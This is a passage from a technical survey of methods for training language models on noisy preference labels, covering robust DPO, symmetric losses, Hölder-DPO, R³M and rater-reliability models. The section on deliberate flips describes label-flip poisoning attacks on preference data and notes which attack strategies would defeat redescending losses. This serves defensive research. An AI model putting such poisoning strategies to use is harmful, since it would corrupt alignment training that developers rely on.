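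Even ten labels on the same pair may be too few. With a recorded share of 74 per cent, eight or more of the ten will favour the better response about half the time. When that happens, neither the unbiased loss nor the exact likelihood has a minimum at any finite margin, but the likelihood's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so in practice the margin rises slowly.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same construction works for other losses. IPO uses the squared loss $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. Its unbiased version is $m^2-\frac{m}{1-2\varepsilon}+\tfrac14$, which has its minimum at $m=\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the minimum is at 0.83, compared with 0.5 for the original loss. A model can still memorise a wrong label under this loss, but only up to a fixed margin. SLiC's hinge loss does not bound the margin, because its unbiased version also falls without limit.

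### The robust DPO theorem

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that robust DPO approaches the best policy as the data grow. Let $d$ be the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of labelled pairs. The result makes these assumptions:

- Every label flips independently with the same known probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, and the unflipped labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy is log-linear, which means that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. In a language model this corresponds to training only the last layer.
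- The features, the parameters and the true reward are bounded, and the best policy belongs to the class.
- The responses come from the starting policy, and they vary along every direction in the feature space.

With high probability, the average true reward of the trained policy $\hat\pi_n$ then falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$r^*(\pi^*)-r^*(\hat\pi_n)=O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}\right).$$

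The number $\kappa$ is larger when the starting policy covers the features poorly, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins the policy can produce. If margins can reach 4, $\gamma$ is below 0.02, and the factor $1/\gamma$ multiplies the bound by more than 50. The bound depends on noise and data through the factor $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$.

To keep this bound fixed as the error rate rises, $n$ must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which means about 2.8 times as many labels at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 25 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Label errors reduce the information in near-ties by the same factors, and no choice of loss can recover what is lost. Because these factors compare two upper bounds, they don't predict how many more labels a particular project will need.

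The theorem guarantees little for a language model that trains all its weights, because $d$ can be in the billions while $n$ is in the tens of thousands. Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the parameter error for neural policies, but that bound includes a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The theorem does not rule out memorisation, since it covers only models with too few parameters to memorise their data.

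### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues presented robust DPO at ICML in 2024 and tested it on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews positively from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed and trained on 10,000 of them, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped.

| Training method | Average reward after 1,000 steps |
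|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |

They also trained reward models on the flipped labels and optimised policies against them with PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing therefore helped when they trained a separate reward model, although it hurt in DPO.

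This test suited the unbiased loss because the flips were uniform by design and sentiment is a simple quality that thousands of pairs share. Training used batches of 16, so 1,000 steps made fewer than two passes through the data and gave the model little chance to memorise individual labels.

The second task used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues with their original labels. The researchers tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO, got the best accuracy with 0.1, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The score was the improvement in win rate over the starting policy, measured against the dataset's preferred responses. For GPT-2 Large it was 22.2 for DPO, 18.3 for conservative DPO and 24.3 for robust DPO. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters it was 45.8, 39.2 and 51.2. The comparison with conservative DPO favours robust DPO because the researchers tuned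 $\varepsilon$ only for robust DPO, and they did so on part of the test set.

### Robust DPO as a baseline

Later papers mostly use these losses as baselines for their own methods, and the results are mixed. Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with uniform flips and the true rate supplied to both corrections. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. A reward model compared its responses with those of DPO trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50 per cent means equal quality. After two passes through the data, the win rates were:

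| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |

Robust DPO recovered some of the lost performance, while smoothing reduced performance further. After a single pass, the three methods performed almost equally, with average scores of 30.0, 29.3 and 30.4.

Accuracy on clean test pairs gave the opposite ranking. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, conservative DPO ordered 66.9 per cent of pairs correctly, DPO 65.3 and robust DPO 64.3. This may be because the policies had not yet moved far enough from their starting point. A second pass also improved DPO on clean labels considerably. The unbiased loss makes margins larger and smoothing limits them, so some of robust DPO's gain may be unrelated to wrong labels. Running robust DPO with a positive $\varepsilon$ on clean labels would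 test this, but Luo and colleagues did so only in simulations.

Those simulations used artificial data in which the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, and $\varepsilon$ was tuned separately for each method on clean validation labels. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the relative error in the estimated weights was 0.56 for the ordinary loss, 0.61 for smoothing, 0.30 for the unbiased loss and 0.29 for the exact likelihood. Almost all of the improvement was in the size of the weights. The error in their direction, which determines how the model ranks responses, barely changed, as expected if uniform flips mainly shrink margins. The exact likelihood did slightly better than the unbiased loss at every flip rate tested.

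When flips depend on content, the assumption behind all three losses fails. *When Human Preferences Flip* tested this with flips that depended on features of the responses such as their length. On UltraFeedback with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the small model Pythia-1B achieved these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 59.0% | 66.1% |
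| Robust DPO | 61.7% | 54.9% |

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, robust DPO's accuracy fell to 47.7 per cent, which is below chance. On another dataset, HH_Golden, with 10 per cent of labels flipped, its win rate was 82.8 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for conservative DPO and 34.1 per cent for plain DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, neither robust nor conservative DPO consistently beat plain DPO.

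Smoothing has done poorly when no label flips are added. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared conservative DPO, which uses smoothing, with plain DPO for three models on seven benchmarks, using the original UltraFeedback labels. Conservative DPO won more than half its comparisons in only 3 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. The results table also has a row called "rDPO", but that method is attributed in the list of baselines to a paper other than that of Chowdhury and colleagues, so it may not be their loss.

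### Choosing the error rate

In most of these tests the researchers knew the flip rate because they had added the flips themselves. The rate is much less certain with real labels. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies estimating that 20 to 40 per cent of preferences are wrong or ambiguous. The unbiased loss adds 1/3 to every gradient weight at a flip rate of 20 per cent, and 2 at 40 per cent.

In the example with a recorded share of 74 per cent, the true error rate is 0.2. If the developer assumes an error rate of $\hat\varepsilon$, the exact and unbiased losses give an estimate of $(0.74-\hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$ for the true preference.

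| Assumed error rate | Margin from the exact or unbiased loss | Margin from smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | no limit | 0.39 |

Overestimating the error rate is more dangerous than underestimating it, which leaves some of the shrinkage in place. An assumed rate of 0.25 nearly doubles the margin, and at 0.3 the formula gives a preference of 110 per cent, which no finite margin can match. For the exact and unbiased losses, it is therefore safer to choose a rate near the lower end of the plausible range. Smoothing never makes margins grow without bound, but raising its $\varepsilon$ shrinks them further.

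In simulations by Luo and colleagues, correcting for flipped labels increased the error when no labels were flipped. The relative error was 0.16 for the ordinary loss, 0.31 for the exact likelihood and 0.45 for the unbiased loss. The last two always assumed a flip rate above zero, even after tuning.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, that is, by training with several values and comparing the results on held-out pairs. The unbiased loss is unsuitable for this comparison because a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers it automatically. For a margin of 2, it is −0.54 at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −3.87 at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Accuracy shows which model ranks responses best, even if the held-out labels contain uniform flips, but it doesn't measure the size of the margins. The ordinary loss measures both ranking and margin size when the held-out labels are clean. If they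 contain flips, it favors the shrunken margins that the correction is meant to remove.

A few hundred gold labels can be used to estimate $\varepsilon$ directly and later to check the trained model. Without them, a developer can fit $\varepsilon$ together with the reward model by maximising the exact likelihood. This works only if the data contain many clear pairs, where almost all contrary labels are flips. On close pairs, a higher error rate with larger margins fits the labels as well as a lower error rate with smaller margins.

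No single correction value is right if the error rate varies with content. In the earlier example, where raters misjudged correctness 40 per cent of the time and politeness 5 per cent, the ordinary loss learned margins of 0.32 for correctness and 0.89 for politeness. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average error rate is 0.225, and correcting with that value gives margins of 0.60 and 1.97. Both margins grow, but the politeness margin is still larger, and the gap widens from 0.57 to 1.37.

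## Loss functions that limit the influence of wrong labels

Every correction in the previous section needs an error rate. A second family of losses works without one by limiting how much a single label can influence the model.

The logistic loss does little to limit the influence of wrong labels. With $m$ again the margin in favour of the recorded winner, a label that contradicts a confident model has a gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ close to 1, while correct labels lose weight as the model learns them. Suppose the model orders every pair correctly by a margin of 4, and 5 per cent of the labels are flipped. Each flipped label has a weight of 0.982 and each correct one 0.018, so the flipped labels contribute 74 per cent of the total weight. At this stage a large model can reduce its loss by memorising the flipped pairs one by one.

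A loss that depends only on the margin can't reduce the weight of these flipped labels without also reducing the weight of correct labels on hard pairs.

### Symmetric losses

A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every margin $m$. The logistic loss is not symmetric, since this sum is 1.39 at $m=0$ and 4.04 at $m=4$. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(m)=\sigma(-m)$, is symmetric with $K=1$.

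Symmetry makes uniform flips harmless on average. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the response the rater meant, a flip replaces $\ell(m)$ with $\ell(-m)$, and the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\big(K-\ell(m)\big)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon K.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, this is the original loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Neither constant moves the minimum, so training doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$.

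Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied symmetric losses to DPO's implicit rewards in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, and called the method SymPO. They also allowed for two error rates, one for pairs whose first response is better and one for the rest. Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the margin, so the two rates can be replaced by their average if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. Their example of a rater who always favours GPT-4 over an older model does not meet that condition, because a reward model can recognise GPT-4's style in either position.

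Nishimori and colleagues' main theorem shows that minimising a symmetric loss gives the better response in each pair the higher reward. It assumes unlimited data covering every pair of responses, and raters who would choose the better response more than half the time if no labels were flipped. They also proved that a policy optimised for any reward that ranks responses correctly, with the usual KL penalty, achieves higher true reward than the reference policy. This guarantee is modest, because the policy can still fall far short of the best one.

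The logistic loss has the same ranking guarantee under the same assumptions, because uniform flips never turn a majority into a minority. A symmetric loss helps when the model cannot fit every pair separately. Such flips can then change which reward model minimises the logistic loss, as in the earlier example where the second-best of four answers ranked first, but not which one minimises a symmetric loss.

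However, symmetric losses discard the strength of a preference. If more than half of the labels on a pair favour one response, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the split is 51–49 or 99–1. The margins stay finite only because training is limited and the model is constrained. A reward with equal margins everywhere would encourage the confident, unchecked answers in the earlier example, which help slightly on most prompts but do serious harm on the rest.

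Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often the model ranked the larger digit higher. Besides the sigmoid loss, they tried two other symmetric losses. The unhinged loss is $1-m$. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from −1 to 1, and is constant elsewhere.

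| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

A hundred passes probably gave the network time to memorise many flipped labels, which favours losses that resist memorisation. The unhinged loss did poorly without added flips because it gives every label the same weight, so training never shifts from the pairs the model has learned to those it still gets wrong.

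The gains were smaller for language models. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one pass on 20,000 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with reference responses. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the win rate on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) was 82.1 per cent with the sigmoid loss and 79.6 per cent with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the rates were 60.7 and 55.5 per cent. Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO, even when given the true error rate. Over half of the sigmoid loss's gain appeared without added flips, either because the original labels contain errors or because the loss helps for another reason. The ten random seeds varied only the generated responses, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), describes SymPO's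 performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" than that of existing robust methods.

### Redescending losses

In robust statistics, an influence function measures how much the fitted parameters change when a tiny share of bad data enters the dataset. A loss is called redescending if a data point's influence falls to zero as the point becomes more extreme. In preference data, an extreme point is a flipped label on a pair that the model orders correctly by a very large margin.

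Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, state a theorem that five existing losses lack this property. As a flipped label becomes more extreme, its gradient weight approaches 1 under DPO. With the correction set to 0.2, the limit is 0.8 under conservative DPO and 1.33 under robust DPO. Under IPO's squared loss, the weight grows without bound. The fifth loss is distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), a more doubtful case discussed below.

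Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence implicit in the logistic loss with one that is less sensitive to outliers. The loss on one pair is

$$\ell(m)=-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}+\gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ suppresses contradicted labels more strongly. Its gradient weight is $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^\gamma\,\sigma(-m)^2$. The factor $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ tends to zero as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. The weight in the theorem, $\sigma(m)^\gamma\sigma(-m)$, differs slightly because training approximates part of the divergence by an average over the data, but it vanishes in the same way.

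At the default, $\gamma=2$, the loss is $2\sigma(m)^3-3\sigma(m)^2$. Adding its values at $m$ and $-m$ always gives −1, so the default Hölder-DPO loss is also symmetric. Conversely, the sigmoid loss is redescending, since its gradient weight is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. The two methods come from different theories but have gradients of nearly the same shape:

| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin 0 | Margin 4 |
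|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ramp (symmetric, redescending) | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric, redescending) | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ (symmetric, redescending) | 0.002 | 0.375 | 0.002 |

The 2017 likelihood from Christiano and colleagues, which allows for a constant chance of error, also redescends, so the paper's claim that no existing method does is too broad.

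The first column also shows that limiting the influence of wrong labels slows learning on hard pairs. Suppose each margin moves at a speed equal to its gradient weight. A correct label then needs 5 units of time to raise a margin from −4 to 0 under the logistic loss, 63 under the sigmoid loss and 289 under Hölder-DPO. DPO starts with every margin at zero, but a pair's margin can fall to −4 if the model learns a rule from other pairs that fails on this one, for example that a longer proof is better.

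A redescending loss does not fully protect against wrong labels. The influence function describes only the effect of a tiny share of flipped labels. A flipped label's weight vanishes only when the model is confident, so flips on close pairs keep a large weight. At the start of training all margins are zero, so flipped and correct labels have equal weight and the model moves in the direction the majority of labels favors.

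Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method with 40 per cent of labels flipped in OASST1, a dataset of multilingual conversations. GPT-4 judged the responses:

| Method | Ministral-8B win rate | NeMo-12B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong without any gold labels. Let $\sigma_i$ be the trained model's probability for the $i$-th recorded label, and $N$ the number of pairs. The estimate is

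$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)\big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\gamma}\big)}{N\sum_i\sigma_i^{1+\gamma}}.$$

If the model gives every correct label a probability near 1 and every flipped label a probability near 0, the fraction equals the share of correct labels. The method assumes that flipped labels are this improbable, which is false for near-ties. Suppose careful raters split 80–20 on every pair and nobody makes a mistake. A model that predicts those shares exactly gives $\hat\varepsilon=0.14$ at $\gamma=2$, and one that pushes its probabilities to 0 and 1 gives 0.20. A model that learns nothing and gives every label a probability of one half yields an estimate of zero, even if every label is random.

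In a test on film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20 per cent and then levelled off. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the estimate was 24 per cent at $\gamma=2$, 41 per cent at $\gamma=6$ and 44 per cent at $\gamma=8$. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell from these figures which $\gamma$ to use. Estimates were nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which GPT-4 rewrote the preferred responses, but flipped labels are easier to detect there because a model can easily recognise GPT-4's style.

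The method estimates that about 25 per cent of the labels in the original HH data are wrong. Converting the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers into an error rate gives the same figure. Both calculations count near-ties as errors. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs and found that many involved harmful requests where both responses gave the information instead of refusing. Reversing these labels would not correct anything, because neither response is acceptable.

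### Distributionally robust DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which lets the weights of the pairs shift within a limited distance of the original data. Distributionally robust methods usually choose the worst such weighting, which emphasises pairs the model gets wrong. The paper describes Dr. DPO in those terms, but its formula chooses the weighting that best fits the model:

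$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

It therefore guards against wrong labels by moving weight away from pairs whose labels contradict the model's predictions. A smaller $\beta'$ moves more weight.

At the default $\beta'=1$, the Dr. DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the average of $\sigma(m)$. The sigmoid loss averages $1-\sigma(m)$, so both losses have the same minimizer, and within a training batch their gradients differ only in scale. A flipped label that shares a batch with correct ones loses its weight as the model becomes confident, so Dr. DPO also redescends in this setting. The Hölder-DPO theorem reaches the opposite conclusion, apparently because it averages over flipped pairs alone, which cancels the effect.

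Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH with labels flipped uniformly at random. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ordered 58.8 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent for DPO and 57.1 per cent for robust DPO. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 61.7 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for DPO. But Dr. DPO's win rate was lower without added flips, at 56.7 per cent. Flipping labels should not improve a policy, so the win rates probably contain several points of measurement noise.

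### A correction term for each pair

Another approach treats wrong labels as rare exceptions. In Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the method R³M adds a separate correction $\delta_i$ to the margin of each pair and penalises its size:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big].$$

This penalty sets most corrections to exactly zero. For a fixed reward model, the best correction has a closed form, so the method adds almost no computing cost:

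$$\delta_i=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-m_i,\;0\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, the threshold $\log(1/\lambda-1)$ is 0.85. A label with a margin of −4 gets a correction of 4.85, which raises its corrected margin to 0.85 and lowers its gradient weight from 0.98 to 0.30. Any other margin below the threshold leads to the same weight, so R³M amounts to capping the logistic gradient at $\lambda$:

$$\text{gradient weight}=\min\{\sigma(-m),\,\lambda\}.$$

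With R³M, flipped labels and correct labels on hard pairs always keep some influence. The reward model therefore corrects its mistakes faster than it would with a redescending loss, but clearly flipped labels also influence it more.

Bukharin and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error of the learned reward that is proportional to $(s+d)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $d$ the number of rewards to learn and $n$ the number of pairs. The bound guarantees that corruption becomes harmless only if the corrupted share of the data shrinks towards zero, so it gives no such guarantee for a constant error rate of 10 per cent. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that it corresponds to $\lambda=1$ in the formula above. The logistic gradient never reaches 1, so every correction is then zero and R³M is identical to ordinary training. The bound therefore applies equally to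 both methods, so evidence that the corrections help has to come from experiments.

In simulated robot control, R³M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 combinations of task, kind of error and amount of error. The errors were mistakes on close pairs, judgements that overweight the end of a clip, and flips of the clearest pairs. The researchers tuned the settings using the true reward, which a real project doesn't have. Flips of the clearest pairs did by far the most harm. With a quarter of labels flipped this way, ordinary training earned 8 to 21 per cent of the return from training on the true reward, and R³M earned 16 to 26 per cent. This contradicts the finding in *Aligning to Illusions* that flips on large-margin pairs leave most of the signal intact, and it fits the logistic gradient better.

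For language models, the method raised Llama 2's win rate over its starting point from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent on HH dialogue, and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent on summarisation. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. R³M gave a positive correction to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue pairs and 10.8 per cent of the summarisation pairs. A positive correction means only that a pair's margin is below the threshold, so these shares don't measure the rate of wrong labels. A correctly labelled close pair can also receive one, and changing $\lambda$ would change how many pairs do.

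### When flips follow a rule

All of these methods use the model's own predictions to decide which labels should get less weight. This works when every label is equally likely to be flipped, because most labels on any kind of pair are still right. If errors follow a pattern, the model may learn the pattern and then discount the correct labels that contradict it.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested both cases in *Learning Where It Matters*, which introduced geometric anchoring (GAPO). This method gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins instead of those with negative ones. For each batch, GAPO computes the small change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the average margin. It applies this change temporarily, measures how far each pair's margin falls, and restores the parameters. Pairs whose margins fall furthest get the smallest weights in the real update. The extra step roughly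 doubles the training time.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on HH with two kinds of flips. Random flips affected all pairs equally, while length-dependent flips made shorter responses look better. The table gives accuracy on test pairs:

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr. DPO, length-dependent flips | GAPO, length-dependent flips |
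|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips, but fell below both DPO and chance once length-dependent flips reached 20 per cent. This is probably because the model learned early in training to prefer short responses. Correct labels in favour of longer responses then had negative margins, so Dr. DPO gave them little weight, whereas the logistic loss would have kept pushing the model to fit them.

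When most labels on some kind of pair are wrong, a symmetric loss makes the error worse than the logistic loss does. If 60 per cent are wrong, a reward model trained with the logistic loss learns the wrong order with a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. In the symmetric loss, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative at $\varepsilon=0.6$, so an infinite margin in the wrong direction minimises the loss.

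GAPO held up better, but at 40 per cent length-dependent flips, it and DPO both scored 52 per cent, barely above guessing. Some of GAPO's advantage may come from dividing each response's log-probability by its length, rather than from anchoring. SimPO also does this, but DPO and Dr. DPO do not. Running SimPO on the same length-dependent flips would separate the two effects. In a further test, which trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20 per cent random flips, GAPO and Dr. DPO had similar length-adjusted win rates of 27.8 and 27.4 per cent, while SimPO scored 25.1 per cent.

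GAPO's weights only weakly separate wrong labels from correct ones. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, 30.1 per cent of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were wrong, compared with 16.9 per cent in the highest-weighted fifth. Most of the labels that lost weight were therefore correct, so Cho and colleagues present the weights as a precaution against fragile updates, not a way to detect errors.

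Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that one weight per pair is too coarse, because a wrong answer can contain correct reasoning and a good answer can contain a mistake. Their method assigns weights to individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In theory, a token should get less weight when its pair's label is more likely to be flipped and when the token's gradient is larger. The flip probabilities are unknown, so in practice the method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in the two responses. This again relies on the model's own predictions, and it could discount the wrong tokens if the model has learned a biased rule.

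### Deliberate flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attackers who choose which labels to flip. It considers log-linear policies, the simple class in the robust DPO theorem. A flip replaces a pull of $\sigma(-m)$ in one direction with a pull of $\sigma(m)$ in the other, so the total change is 1, whatever the model currently predicts. The size of the resulting shift in the gradient is $\beta$ times the distance between the feature vectors of the two responses. A defender can therefore compute before training how much damage each flip could do.

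Yang and colleagues' defence, called trimming, removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could do the most damage, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. It doesn't try to identify which labels were flipped. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. For any choice of up to $K$ flips, Yang and colleagues bound how far the gradient under either method can be from its value on clean data. The bound accounts separately for flips that survive the defence and useful data that the defence loses. The guarantee fails if there are more than $K$ flips, but setting $K$ too high makes the defence discard more good labels than necessary.

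They tested the defences on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes, with 48,000 labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence from the policy that clean labels would have produced, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the most potential impact, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the soft version and 0.018 for trimming. The design of this test favours trimming, because the defender ranks pairs by the same measure as the attacker and knows how many were flipped.

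A second attack flipped labels to steer the model towards a particular policy. Against this attack, a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters gave a divergence of 0.130 without trimming. Adding soft trimming lowered it to 0.123, and full trimming lowered it to 0.118. Against the first attack, the same penalty made both defences worse. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy can't tell from these results whether to use the penalty.

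The redescending losses might resist an attacker who scatters flips across clear pairs, since the remaining correct labels would make those flips look like outliers. They would fail against an attacker who flips most of the labels on a single topic, because the model would learn the reversed preference and discount the remaining correct labels. If those flips came from a few raters, comparing these raters' labels elsewhere in the dataset with other people's may still reveal them.

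## Estimating how reliable each rater is

The losses in the previous two sections do not depend on who gave each label. If a dataset records the rater, a developer can compare each person's labels with what others choose on similar pairs. Someone who often disagrees with the other raters probably makes more mistakes, so training can give less weight to all of that person's labels, including those on pairs that nobody else judged.

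### Two models of an unreliable rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model called Crowd-BT. Rater $j$ reports the shared preference with probability $q_j$ and its reverse otherwise. If $m$ is the true margin in favour of a response, the chance that rater $j$ chooses it is

$$q_j\,\sigma(m)+(1-q_j)\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is the exact likelihood from the section on known error rates, with a separate error rate $\varepsilon_j=1-q_j$ for each person.

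The rationality model is the formula $\sigma(b_j m)$ from the section on choosing raters, where the coefficient $b_j$ multiplies the margin $m$. A rater with $b_j$ near 1 follows the shared reward as closely as the Bradley–Terry model expects, one with $b_j$ near 0 guesses, and one with $b_j$ near −1 tends to choose the worse response. In Crowd-BT, these raters would have $q_j$ near 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) fitted such coefficients to crowdsourced rankings in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* and allowed them to be negative.

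The two models agree on close pairs and differ on easy ones. The table shows how often a rater chooses the better response:

| True margin | Reliable rater | Crowd-BT, $q=0.8$ | Rationality model, $b=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 99.2% |

Near a margin of zero, the curves coincide whenever $b=2q-1$. On very easy pairs, the Crowd-BT rater still gets one in five wrong, like someone who often clicks without reading. The rationality rater gets almost all of them right, like someone who reads carefully but misses subtle differences. A few dozen obvious pairs per rater would show which model fits better.

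The choice of rater model affects training. Suppose a label contradicts a learned margin of 4. Crowd-BT with $q=0.8$ gives the label a gradient weight of 0.05, because a careless mistake is the most likely explanation. The rationality model with $b=0.6$ gives it a weight of 0.55, because mistakes on easy pairs should be rare under that model, so the contradiction counts as evidence that the reward is wrong.

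### How reliability changes a vote

Suppose one rater prefers response A and two prefer response B. From past work, the developer knows that the first rater picks the better response 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent of the time. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and the raters err independently, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4,$$

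so the probability that A is better is 0.8, although the majority chose B. In general, a rater with accuracy $a$ contributes $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ to the log-odds. That is 2.20 for the accurate rater and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six of them to outvote the first.

This verdict depends heavily on the first rater's estimated accuracy. If their true accuracy is 0.7, the probability that A is better falls to 0.51. Such errors are likely when a rater has labelled few gold items. A rater who got five out of five right has an observed accuracy of 1, which would give their vote infinite weight. A common remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of all raters. For example, adding eight imaginary correct labels and two wrong ones turns five out of five into $13/15=0.87$. Raj's *PEBS* applies the same principle to differences in how people use rating scales. It fits an offset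 and a slope for each rater and shrinks both towards the population average. On PRISM, this reduced the error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.6 per cent compared with a single correction for everyone.

### Estimating rewards and reliabilities together

Without gold labels, a developer has to estimate each rater's reliability and the rewards from the same data. Dawid and Skene's alternating method, expectation–maximization (EM), can do this. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply it to the rationality model in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, scores a fixed list of items that many people have compared.

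The logistic likelihood has no closed-form maximum, so BoRaEM attaches a hidden variable, known as a Pólya–Gamma variable, to each comparison. Once these variables have values, the log-likelihood is quadratic in the rewards for fixed coefficients, and quadratic in the coefficients for fixed rewards. Let $d_i$ be the winner's current score minus the loser's in comparison $i$, made by rater $j$. Each round goes as follows:

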